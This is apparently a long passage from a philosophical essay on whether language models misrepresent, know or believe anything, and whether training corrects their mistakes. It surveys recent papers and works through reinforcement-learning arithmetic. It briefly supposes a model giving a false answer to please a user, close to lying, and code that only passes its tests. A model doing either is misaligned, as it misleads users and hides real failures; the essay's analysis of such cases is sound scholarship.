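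The first standard can reasonably be called the model's own, because it shaped nearly all of the weights. But it measures next-token prediction rather than truth. The dialogue concludes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting well "by its own lights". The model is then wrong only relative to the people who read it, as a false sentence in Wikipedia is.

The facts have the opposite weakness as a standard. They always determine correctly whether a sentence is true, but a false sentence is also false when a parrot repeats it, so they don't show that the error is the speaker's own. Something has to connect the model with this standard, and the two obvious candidates are the raters and the purpose of deployment.

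The standards differ more clearly on the caretaker's invented birthday. By the first standard, the model made no error, because it could not have predicted the text any better. Raters cannot check the date and may well prefer a confident reply to "I don't know", so "14 March" could even be a success by their standard. The answer counts as an error only when judged by the assistant's purpose or the caretaker's actual date of birth.

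"14 March" could be a misrepresentation even though the caretaker's birthday played no part in training and so could not have selected any state, because functions can be more general than the cases that selected them. Millikan's example is the honeybee's dance, whose direction and length other bees use to find nectar. A dance can be wrong about a meadow that no bee has visited before, because evolution selected the general rule that matches dances to places. If training similarly selected a general way of matching people with their dates of birth, a wrong date for the caretaker would break that rule.

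### What raters can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on post-training. They argue that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training selected it because carrying that information helped.

Text can supply information about the world because what people write depends partly on what the world is like. A model gets its information about Canberra from other people's sentences, and most people learn about quarks and ancient cities the same way.

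Post-training can provide this selection, since developers adjust assistants to be factually accurate, among other things. A state that helps a model give true answers survives this process because of the information it carries, and whether it succeeds depends on the facts. If such a state later leads the model to answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, the state has failed at what training selected it for, and the model has misrepresented the capital.

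Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough where strict rules generate the text, as in a board game. Capital cities are a less favourable case. A false record of a game's moves soon breaks the game's rules, but a writer can call Sydney the capital of Australia for a whole page without breaking any rule of English.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes this account of training. It accepts function-based theories for the sake of argument and examines whether models have the right history of selection. It concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent how often words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers. If this is right, the answer "Sydney" could misrepresent what people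 believe about the capital, but not the capital itself.

If every rater believed Sydney was Australia's capital, post-training would strengthen whatever states led to the answer "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra. This suggests that post-training selects states according to raters' beliefs rather than the facts. A defender can reply that a teacher's beliefs also determine which answers a child learns to give. If the teacher is wrong about Australia, the child still ends up with a false belief about Australia, rather than a true belief about what the teacher thinks.

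The reply seems partly fair, but the child already had thoughts about cities and countries, so the lesson didn't have to establish what the child's belief was about. The dispute is over whether a model had anything comparable before post-training. A better defence would start from why raters approve of an answer. If they check reliable sources, they approve of "Canberra" because it is the capital, and that fact helps explain which of the model's states survive training. The fact explains much less if raters go by whether the answer sounds right. The case for world-directed functions therefore depends on how raters judge answers, and is stronger for capitals than for obscure dates.

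Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a state refers to something in the world, not how it relates to other representations, but argues that they have not answered it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that less is at stake, because a system may be competent about the world, and even understand things, without having states directed at the world. If that is right, a model could answer questions about Australia very well even though all its own errors were, strictly speaking, about people's beliefs.

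### Functions that come from use

The 2026 conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* suggests looking for functions in the model's use instead of its history. A system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company offers for factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict tokens.

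According to the abstract, engineers' intentions can give the parts of a neural network functions, even though the engineers usually don't know what those parts do. Its example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still had the function of forming such plates, because that was how they contributed to what the builders wanted. Similarly, a state inside a chatbot can have the function of carrying information about capitals if that is how it contributes to correct answers, and such a state misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

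This proposal matches how most users would judge "Sydney", and it fits the practice of researchers who examine models to find out why they fail at their present tasks. It also implies, as some will dislike, that whether an internal state misrepresents something can depend on how the model is used. Suppose two companies use identical weights, one in a geography assistant and the other in a program that writes wrong options for quizzes. The same internal state produces "Sydney" in both, but it misrepresents the capital in the assistant and may be working properly in the quiz program.

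An error can be a system's own even when the standard comes from its users. We say that a slow clock is wrong, not its owner, although clocks have to keep time only because people want them to. An assistant's false answer is its own error in the same sense. This sense is weaker than the one that applies to a frog, whose mistakes would leave it hungry whatever anybody intended.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also looks to people for the standard but reaches a less generous conclusion. Philosophers of science distinguish misrepresentation, as in an inaccurate map of Lisbon, from misuse, as when someone uses an accurate map of Lisbon to find their way around Brussels. Ruyant thinks that norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and that the makers of a language model set these norms when they filter the training text and adjust the model's answers.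 On this view, the model represents a class of appropriate texts, and a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user's imagination plays a large part.

"Sydney" is a poor example of the class if the makers count only true answers as appropriate, but it may be a good one if they count anything that a helpful assistant might plausibly write. In that case, the user who relied on it is like the traveller in Brussels. But the norms of use surely include what the makers tell the public, so it would be odd for a company to advertise an assistant as a source of facts and then call relying on its facts misuse.

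### Maps without a reader

Some researchers have looked for a connection between a model and the world in the structure of the model's internal states. A model represents each colour word as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the distances between these points partly match how similar the colours are. The points for "red" and "orange", for example, tend to lie closer together than those for "red" and "green". Other researchers have found directions in such spaces that correspond to the order of historical events and the positions of places.

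Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns against concluding from structural correspondences alone that these models represent colours, times and places. Such correspondences are very easy to find, so if they were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything. A correspondence supports representation only if the system exploits it and the system's success at some task depends on how good the match is. According to several models of rat navigation, certain cells in a rat's brain meet this condition. Each cell is most active in a particular place, cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat uses these connections to find a short route through a maze to its goal. If the connections matched the maze less well, the rat would get lost more often.

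The condition also gives a standard of error, since a map that guides action can lead its user to the wrong place. But a language model that deals only in text does not navigate a maze. Its task seems to be writing, and it may succeed because its internal structure matches a structure in the writing. Williams notes that an internal structure can match the world merely because it matches something else that does. For example, people might use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences because the colours look alike. The model's points could then match the colours by matching the sentences.

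Williams still thinks models may represent the world in this way, and treats the question as one for experiment. Researchers would have to show that a model succeeds at some task about the world because of the match. For capitals, they could distort a model's internal map of places and test whether its answers about distances and routes get worse in the way they would expect from the distortion. Even then, a sceptic could say that the task was to match other people's sentences about distances.

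Othello allows cleaner tests because the game consists entirely of its rules and positions. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues compared models trained on move records with a model that also received pictures of the board. The pictures improved predictions of the next move and made the model's internal representations more robust to irrelevant changes. This doesn't show that text alone is insufficient. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because a model can learn patterns in pictures as easily as patterns in words.

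### Meaning borrowed from English

"Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a false English sentence, whatever happens inside the system that produced it. One can therefore explain what a model's words mean without attributing meaning to its internal states. On this approach, the words get their meaning from a language that people already speak.

According to Gareth Evans's theory of names, the people who live in Canberra or deal with it directly keep the name attached to the city. Others pick up the name and use it to refer to the same city, though they may know almost nothing about it. If a language model can pick up the name in the same way, its "Canberra" refers to Canberra. Millikan's theory of language gives a similar result. It holds that words survive because speakers and hearers benefit from using them in a certain way, as they do with the word "capital". A model reproduces words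 that already have this history, so it doesn't need a history of its own.

This approach makes sense of how people use chatbots. They rightly take "Sydney" to refer to Sydney, and someone who books a flight because of the false answer has acted on a false statement. But on this approach, the sentence can be false without the model being in error, just as a misprint can make a true sentence false even though nothing in the printing press represents the subject. Borrowed meaning therefore explains why the answer is false but leaves open whether the model has misrepresented anything.

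### Answers that a program checks

Human opinion plays a smaller part when a program checks the answers in post-training. Suppose a model has to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". A short program can count the letters and reward the model only when it answers "one". A rater who thought there were two would have no influence. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* bases its conclusion on human beliefs in text and ratings. That reasoning doesn't easily extend to a reward like this one, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's does. On their account, a state that survives because it carries information about the letters has the function of carrying it, so a wrong count is the model's own error.

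A proof-checking program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the checker works properly, it accepts all valid proofs and no others, which human raters never quite do. Someone still has to translate the original question into the checker's formal language, and a valid proof of a badly translated statement may leave the question unanswered.

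Tests of computer code are less reliable, because they cover only some cases. Suppose a model must write a program that recognises leap years, and the developers test the result on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The rule "every year divisible by four" passes all four tests but wrongly makes 2100 a leap year. It is unclear whether training selected for recognising leap years or for passing those tests. If it selected for passing the tests, the mistake about 2100 is not the model's own error, just as a state that means "horse, or cow at night" is not in error when a cow at night triggers it. The mistake is easier to classify by the developers' purpose than by the history of training, because the developers wanted a program that recognises leap years.

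No calculation shows that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A program can compare the model's answer with a stored one, but a person or another model supplied that answer, and it could be wrong. Automatic checking therefore changes the standard much more for arithmetic, proofs and code than for ordinary facts. It still reduces the influence of tone and confidence for those facts, because the program marks "Sydney" wrong however persuasively the model argues for it.

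Robots have a more direct connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on records of bodily movement as well as language and images. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that have the intended effect. If a robot reaches for a cup that is not there, it fails to grasp anything, regardless of what observers believe.

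Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask which part of a system has the representations, since many assistants now combine a language model with search, memory and the ability to run code. Suppose an assistant looks up Australia's capital, finds a page that names Sydney, and repeats it. The model may have represented the page correctly, but the assistant as a whole was supposed to report the capital, and its answer is false.

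## Whether language models know or believe anything

If someone buys a ticket to Sydney to deliver a petition to the Australian parliament, a false belief about where parliament sits explains the purchase. When a language model says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a false belief can explain the answer only if models can have beliefs. Similarly, a model can be ignorant only if models can know things. If they can't, then however many facts its weights encode, a model that doesn't know about Canberra isn't ignorant, just as Spinoza's stone isn't blind. Users could still complain that the product is faulty, as they could about a misprinted atlas.

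Peels defends the view that ignorance is the lack of true belief. On this view, a model could be ignorant even if it could never know anything, as long as it could have beliefs.

Researchers often count a fact as known if a model correctly completes one sentence about it. But a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Any account of what models know or believe has to address such inconsistencies.

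### Five definitions of knowledge

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could check in a model. Four of the definitions require belief, and the paper sets a low bar for it. A model believes a statement if it is much more confident in it than in the alternatives. If it gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.05, it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays for a caretaker, it doesn't believe any of them, so a wrong answer of "14 March" is a guess rather than a false belief.

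Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but requires a belief to belong to a coherent system. Fierro and colleagues therefore add that, to know a statement, a model must believe everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it. They tested whether Meta's small Llama 3 8B knows that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. Together these answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model does not know that they are.

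This definition seems harsh. People say that birds fly without denying that penguins are birds, and "mammals do not lay eggs" may be a similar rough generalisation. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, either, since that would include theorems no one has proved yet. The contradiction is clearer for Australia, which has only one capital. If a model confidently answers "Canberra" to one wording of the question and "Sydney" to another, then on this definition it doesn't know that the capital is Canberra, and it doesn't believe that the capital is Sydney either. Its wrong answer shows ignorance without a false belief. A model would have a full false belief only if it answered "Sydney" consistently and accepted what follows, for instance that the national government is based in Sydney.

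Another definition, with roots in Plato, requires a true belief to be justified but not to belong to a coherent system. Researchers could justify a model's answer by tracing it to training text that states the fact, or the model could give sound reasons itself. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama to explain its answer step by step, it defined mammals, listed the platypus's fur and milk, and described egg-laying as an exception. They accept this as a justification. But the model had already given the same answer without any reasoning, so it may have guessed first and found reasons afterwards. On this definition, a model that confidently answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question, and can justify it, may know the capital even if it answers "Sydney" to another wording. A model that gives the caretaker's true birthday by luck doesn't know it, because nothing justifies the answer.

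A justified belief can also be true by luck. Suppose someone sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep, and concludes there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden from view. Linda Zagzebski tries to exclude such cases by defining knowledge as belief that arises from intellectual virtue, meaning that the believer reaches the truth because they aimed at it. In one of her examples, a careful judge convicts the wrong man on false evidence, but someone secretly swaps him for the real killer before sentencing. The judge then sentences the right man, but not as a result of being careful.

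For a model to know something in this sense, truthfulness alone must motivate its belief. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers could look for signs that the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable training text, or that it recalled the answer rather than guessed it. They regard the right test as an open question. A false answer would show that the model did not know the truth, but it would not show why. The model may have followed a popular association or, like the judge, relied on a good source that happened to be wrong.

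By J. L. Austin's more practical definition, someone who knows a fact can use it to make correct and relevant assertions. A model that knows which club Lionel Messi plays for should therefore usually be right about his league and the country he lives in. Because "usually" is enough (Fierro and colleagues give 95% as a possible threshold), Llama does know by this standard that platypuses are mammals. Its answer that mammals don't lay eggs is true of nearly all mammals and would seldom mislead anyone. A model could also know that Canberra is Australia's capital and still occasionally answer "Sydney". Whether a model knows something then depends on which questions count as relevant. Most models will pass if only plain questions about capitals count, but fewer will if quizzes full of wrong answers are included.

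Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and denies that it can be broken down into belief plus something else. Fierro and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model knows a statement if the statement is in its "knowledge bank". If the bank contains whatever the model writes, the model "knows" that Sydney is the capital of Australia and can never make a mistake, so they recommend using other definitions. If the bank is a separate component, nobody has found one in a language model, as far as they know. A more useful part of Williamson's view is that believing something means trying to know it and acting as if one did. A model that answered "Sydney" would have tried and failed to know the capital if, for example, it then booked a flight to Sydney for a user who wanted to visit the national parliament.

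### A survey of philosophers and computer scientists

Fierro and colleagues also asked 105 volunteers to rate informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The table counts ratings of 4 or 5 as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

| Definition of knowledge | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
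| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps with correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

Asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought that models could have knowledge in theory. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human things can know anything, though some respondents may have been thinking of animals.

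Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two groups disagree about models because they define knowledge slightly differently. The figures support this only partly. The virtue definition ranked first among the philosophers and tied for first among the computer scientists, yet the computer scientists were three times as likely to say that models know things. The groups probably also differ about what happens inside a model. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through mailing lists and personal contacts, so the percentages are rough. The survey also left out Sartwell's coherence requirement, which may explain why many philosophers rejected his definition.

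### Predicting words without judging them

All four definitions that require belief depend on the assumption that high confidence in an answer amounts to believing it. Shanahan (2022) disputes this in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He imagines asking a person, Bob, and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that someone has asked him a question, and he wants to inform that person. He could also look at a map, ask an expert or argue the point. The language model inside the chatbot only computes which words are likely to follow others. Knowing that "Burundi" probably comes next is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is not knowledge about the world.

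Shanahan accepts that a language model stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but people who say that Wikipedia "knew" something are not speaking literally. He thinks the model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it can't use these concepts in anything like the way people do. If he is right, a model that answers "Canberra" to a question and "Sydney" to the same question reworded has not contradicted itself, because each wording sets a different prediction task and both answers may be good predictions.

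Shanahan's argument applies most directly to a bare model, meaning the trained network without the software around it. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a whole system has beliefs, and he doesn't rule out that one based on a language model could. But a system with beliefs about the world must be able to revise them in light of evidence from it, and the simple chatbots he had in mind could not. Many current assistants search the web or run code and respond to the results, so they come closer to meeting this condition. Shanahan found talk of belief more compelling for systems that consult Wikipedia, but he still advised caution, because people learn to speak of beliefs while living in a shared world that these systems do not inhabit as we do.

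Shanahan also claims that the internal mechanisms of a bare model cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true, but this doesn't follow from the fact that the model predicts words. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out, some grasp of physics would help a program predict the next words of a physics textbook. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a particular model predicts words this way.

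### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have no meaning. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, even though her sentence would be true if "bat" meant the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker's intention helps determine what her words mean.

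They extend this to all words. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to countless possible languages. A speaker has to connect them with one set of conventions, as a British driver does when using "boot" for a car's storage space. She need not think about conventions, as long as she has a concept of that space and the concept explains why she says "boot".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models have nothing that could do this. Text reaches a model as numbered tokens, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means an animal or a piece of equipment. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that it has any way to register that its numbers stand for words. Training teaches it only which tokens tend to occur together. People who read its output supply the meaning themselves, as they might if an ant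 happened to leave a trail in the shape of an English sentence, though they can still learn from the output.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye call hallucinations false "on their most natural interpretation", but their argument implies that only the interpretation is false, because a meaningless sentence can't be. By the same argument, the model that answers "Canberra" and then "Sydney" hasn't contradicted itself, since both outputs are meaningless. They cite this kind of inconsistency as further evidence. Sita may word her answer in several ways, but all of them express the same belief, whereas a model chooses tokens partly at random and can arrive at incompatible answers.

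One reply is that a model can borrow the meaning of its words from the people who wrote its training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Saul Kripke, answer that a speaker who borrows a word must also intend to use it as the people they learned it from do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so they are not using the name to talk about the emperor.

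Their account of the network is easier to dispute. The token "bat" starts with the same list of numbers in every sentence, but each layer of the network updates that list using the text before the token. By the later layers, "bat" in a passage about cricket has a different list from "bat" in a passage about caves. This removes one reason to think the model can't tell the two meanings apart, though it doesn't show that the model intends anything.

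Hattiangadi and Schoubye's idea of an implicit intention requires only an internal representation of the thing and a connection from that representation to the word. If some state in a model represents Canberra and causes the output "Canberra", the model seems to meet this requirement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that any of the model's states represents the city, so their argument depends on the disputed question of what gives a state its content.

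### Representations and behaviour

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: their internal states carry information, affect behaviour, take part in reasoning that resembles ours, share a structure with what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

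Part of their evidence comes from a model trained on Othello moves. The contents of each square could be predicted from the model's hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that the same internal features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while separate mechanisms produced the final wording. If one state can underlie answers in three languages, one state may also underlie answers to differently worded questions in English. A wrong answer to one of those questions would then not show that the model lacks the state.

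Nearly every theory of belief, including Bennett's, also gives some role to tendencies to act, so representation alone is not enough for belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion about whether language models have such tendencies. They don't think lacking a body rules out beliefs, because a person who could act only by writing text could still have them. Coding assistants also break a large task into steps, write and test programs, and change course when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this by what the assistant believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve.

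An assistant's goals usually come from the user's instructions, and its beliefs may not last beyond the session. Its behaviour also comes from several stages of training and instruction, which may never produce a unified set of aims.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs, because it is hard to say what a model believes if a small change in wording changes its answer. They offer two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one agent believes Australia's capital is Canberra and another believes it is Sydney. Alternatively, the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say what it does not believe.

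Neither reply explains the two wordings very well. Both questions could come up in the same conversation, and it would be strange if a new agent appeared between them. The model might say "Sydney" to please a user who has already insisted on it, but a user who only rephrases the question gives it no such reason. If the model did know better, its answer would be closer to a lie than to a mistake. A more ordinary reply is that people also fail to recall things under some cues without losing their beliefs. This works if "Sydney" is an occasional lapse, but not if the model's answers depend so much on wording that attributing a belief in either city to it doesn't help predict what it will say or do next.

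### Beliefs that ought to fit together

If models have beliefs, we can fairly criticise them for incoherence. Someone who believes both that Sydney is Australia's only capital and that Canberra is ought to give up at least one of those beliefs. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that we are obliged to change a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that we can't be obliged to do what we are unable to do. On her view, a state we are unable to change in response to such evidence isn't a belief. A model's weights stay fixed in use, so her argument might seem to imply that models have no beliefs.

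Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can change its answers within a conversation when it receives examples or corrections. They distinguish the activity that a prompt produces, which can respond to evidence, from the weights, which cannot. Helton's argument might therefore allow models temporary beliefs but not lasting ones. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, then withdraws the answer when the user quotes an atlas. It may have had a false belief for a few minutes. Its tendency to give the same answer to the next user would not be a belief, though that tendency is what most people mean when they say that a model "thinks" the capital is Sydney.

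Beliefs also come in degrees, and a coherent believer should be equally sure of a claim however someone words it. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another fails this test, unless the difference only reflects how well the word fits each sentence. Smolin and Wilder's experiments were less exposed to this problem because they compared stated probabilities with decisions. The most capable models' answers were roughly as consistent with each other as degrees of belief should be, but weaker models' answers were much less consistent. So it may be reasonable to attribute degrees of belief only to some models, and only on some subjects.

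### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues for something between full knowledge and mere prediction. A program that finds "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and repeats it has explicit knowledge. At the other extreme, a system's behaviour may conform to a rule that plays no part in producing it. For example, a program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may act as if it followed a rule about pointed and floppy ears. But its sorting may fit a rule about slit and round pupils equally well, so the behaviour can't show which rule, if either, the program uses.

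The philosopher Martin Davies called the intermediate case tacit knowledge. An internal structure that corresponds to a rule guides the system's behaviour, although nobody has written the rule into the system. Davies set three constraints: semantic description, syntactic structure and causal systematicity. The last means, roughly, that the same structure must be at work in all the cases the rule covers. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding argues that language models can, and that some probably do.

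Part of the evidence comes from experiments that edit facts inside a model. In Budding's example, researchers change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Berlin, and the model then writes that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. An edit that only replaced one word in one sentence would not have this effect. Budding considers the evidence convincing but preliminary.

This account suggests a test for the model that gives two answers. Researchers could edit whatever produces "Canberra" under one wording so that it produces "Perth". If other wordings that used to give "Canberra" now give "Perth" too, one structure produces all of those answers, and the model tacitly knew the capital. The wording that gives "Sydney" would need a separate explanation, such as a stronger association that overrides the structure. If the edit changes only one wording's answer, the model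 had only learned what to write after that wording.

Budding admits that some philosophers would not count tacit knowledge as knowledge. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France normally requires some idea of what France is and what a capital is, and a structure that guides behaviour may involve no such ideas. Researchers can still look for tacit knowledge, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

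Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul have considered another intermediate view, on which success at predicting text in a particular area is a kind of instrumental knowledge, and a model might build knowledge of the world from it. A model that answers a question correctly in one wording but not in another would then have a skill with a narrow range. One objection is that a map or an abacus also helps people succeed at tasks, yet the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use it. Another is that instrumental knowledge usually means understanding how one's actions bring about results, which predicting text need not involve.

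### Three verdicts on a false answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when a user asks for Australia's capital. According to most of these positions, what this answer shows about the model's knowledge or beliefs depends partly on how it answers other questions.

| Position | Ignorance | False belief | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief in a coherent system | If its answers conflict or it has no confident answer | If it is confident of "Sydney" and its other answers fit | If it consistently believes "Canberra" and chance produced the wrong token |
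| True belief with justification or intellectual virtue | If it has no such belief in "Canberra" | If it is confident of "Sydney" | If it has such a belief in "Canberra" and "Sydney" was only a guess |
| Belief that helps with correct predictions | If it often goes wrong on relevant questions | If it is confident of "Sydney" | If "Sydney" was a rare lapse |
| Shanahan | Never for a bare model | Never for a bare model | Always for a bare model |
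| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Never | Never | Always |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | If models can have beliefs and this one has no true belief about the capital | If its behaviour is stable enough for belief and fits "Sydney" | If it said "Sydney" only to please the user, or models have no beliefs |
| Budding | If no internal structure links Australia's capital with Canberra | Left open, since tacit knowledge may not involve belief | If the structure exists but something else overrode it |

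## Whether correction by training is learning from mistakes

Someone who flies to Sydney to deliver a petition to the Australian parliament probably won't do it twice. She notices that the national parliament isn't there, and recognises that the mistake was hers and not the taxi driver's. She then corrects her belief about where parliament sits and remembers the correction, so next year she books a flight to Canberra. If any of these four steps fails, she may make the same mistake again.

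Developers and users correct language models too, but other people or programs often carry out some of the steps.

| Kind of correction | Noticing | Recognising it as one's own | Revising | Retaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training program computes the loss | Does not arise, since the model has given no answer | The program changes the weights | Yes, unless later training undoes it |
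| Reinforcement learning | A rater or a checking program scores the answer | The answer is the model's, but the procedure doesn't need the model to represent this | The program changes the weights | Yes, unless later training undoes it |
| Correction in conversation | The user objects, or the model rereads its answer | The transcript labels the answer as the assistant's | The model writes a new answer | Only while the correction is in the context |

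To recognise a mistake as its own, a model would need to represent itself as the source of the answer. The label on the answer in the transcript is a poor substitute, because a developer could put the same label on another model's answer.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

Suppose again that a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1, and that each name is a single token. The training program samples four answers and gets Canberra, Sydney, Sydney and Melbourne. A checker gives the right answer 1 point and the others 0, so the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the advantages, (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25).

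For each answer, the program calculates the step that would make that answer more probable, then multiplies it by the advantage to get the changes to the scores.

| Sampled answer | Advantage | Sydney's score | Canberra's score | Melbourne's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.75 | −0.450 | +0.525 | −0.075 |
| Sydney | −0.25 | −0.100 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
| Sydney | −0.25 | −0.100 | +0.075 | +0.025 |
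| Melbourne | −0.25 | +0.150 | +0.075 | −0.225 |
| Total | | −0.500 | +0.750 | −0.250 |

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one less so. The penalty for Melbourne by itself even raises Sydney's score, because a penalty only moves probability from one answer to all the others. After the whole training step, the probabilities are about 0.34 for Sydney, 0.59 for Canberra and 0.07 for Melbourne.

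One pretraining step on a sentence ending in "Canberra" had almost the same effect, but it required a text containing the word. In reinforcement learning, the checker may have the right answer, but it contributes only scores to the weight update, so "Canberra" becomes more likely because the model happened to produce it. If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the weights would not have changed. Four samples include "Canberra" about 76% of the time. If the question were about the caretaker's birthday and the model guessed evenly over the year, four samples would include the true date about 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens answers that the model can already give.

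Unlike pretraining, this procedure corrects mistakes, because the checker scores answers the model itself gave. The correction is crude because every token in a long answer usually receives the same advantage. If a solution to a maths problem goes wrong in its last line, training also makes the correct steps before it less probable, whereas a student learning from the mistake would normally look for the step that went wrong.

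Training on a model's own answers may also help it keep what it already knows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models can go on learning, describes a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's probabilities on the new task from where they started. Many sets of weights would solve the new task, and reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, tends to reach one that moves the probabilities little. Training on text from elsewhere has no such tendency and can move them very far.

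### Learning from wrong answers alone

Training normally rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones together, so it is hard to tell how much a model gains from its mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two. They trained a Qwen maths model with 7 billion weights on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version learned only from its right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They counted how many test problems each version solved in one attempt, and how many it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

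| Training | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with a standard method (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

The version that never received credit for a right answer did nearly as well when given one attempt as the version trained on both right and wrong answers. It also kept its ability to occasionally solve hard problems, which the version trained only on right answers partly lost. Rewarding a right answer makes every other answer less probable, including other good solutions, while penalising a wrong one raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities they already have. In the example above, each penalty for Sydney raised Canberra's score three times as much as Melbourne's. The penalties also stop once the model stops making the mistake, whereas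 pretraining goes on adjusting the weights after good predictions.

But a penalty can't supply a missing fact. If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 birthdays and training rules out 14 March, the true date's probability rises only from 1/365 to 1/364. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers refines knowledge the model already has. Their results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, support this. Before this training, the model could solve 94.5% of the test problems in one attempt in thinking mode. With thinking switched off, training on wrong answers alone brought it to 94.0%, while training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

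These experiments used mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and models that were already good at it. Training on wrong answers also didn't always work better. On a harder set of competition problems, the maths model solved 11.6% in one attempt when trained on right answers, compared with 10.0% when trained on wrong ones.

Hamdan and Yuret found that a model learns much more from near misses than from random errors, according to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026). That paper's own method trains a second model to write plausible but wrong solutions for the first to learn from. This is closer to studying a book of common errors than to learning from one's own, so training on mistakes can improve a model without the second of the four steps.

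### Models that correct their own answers

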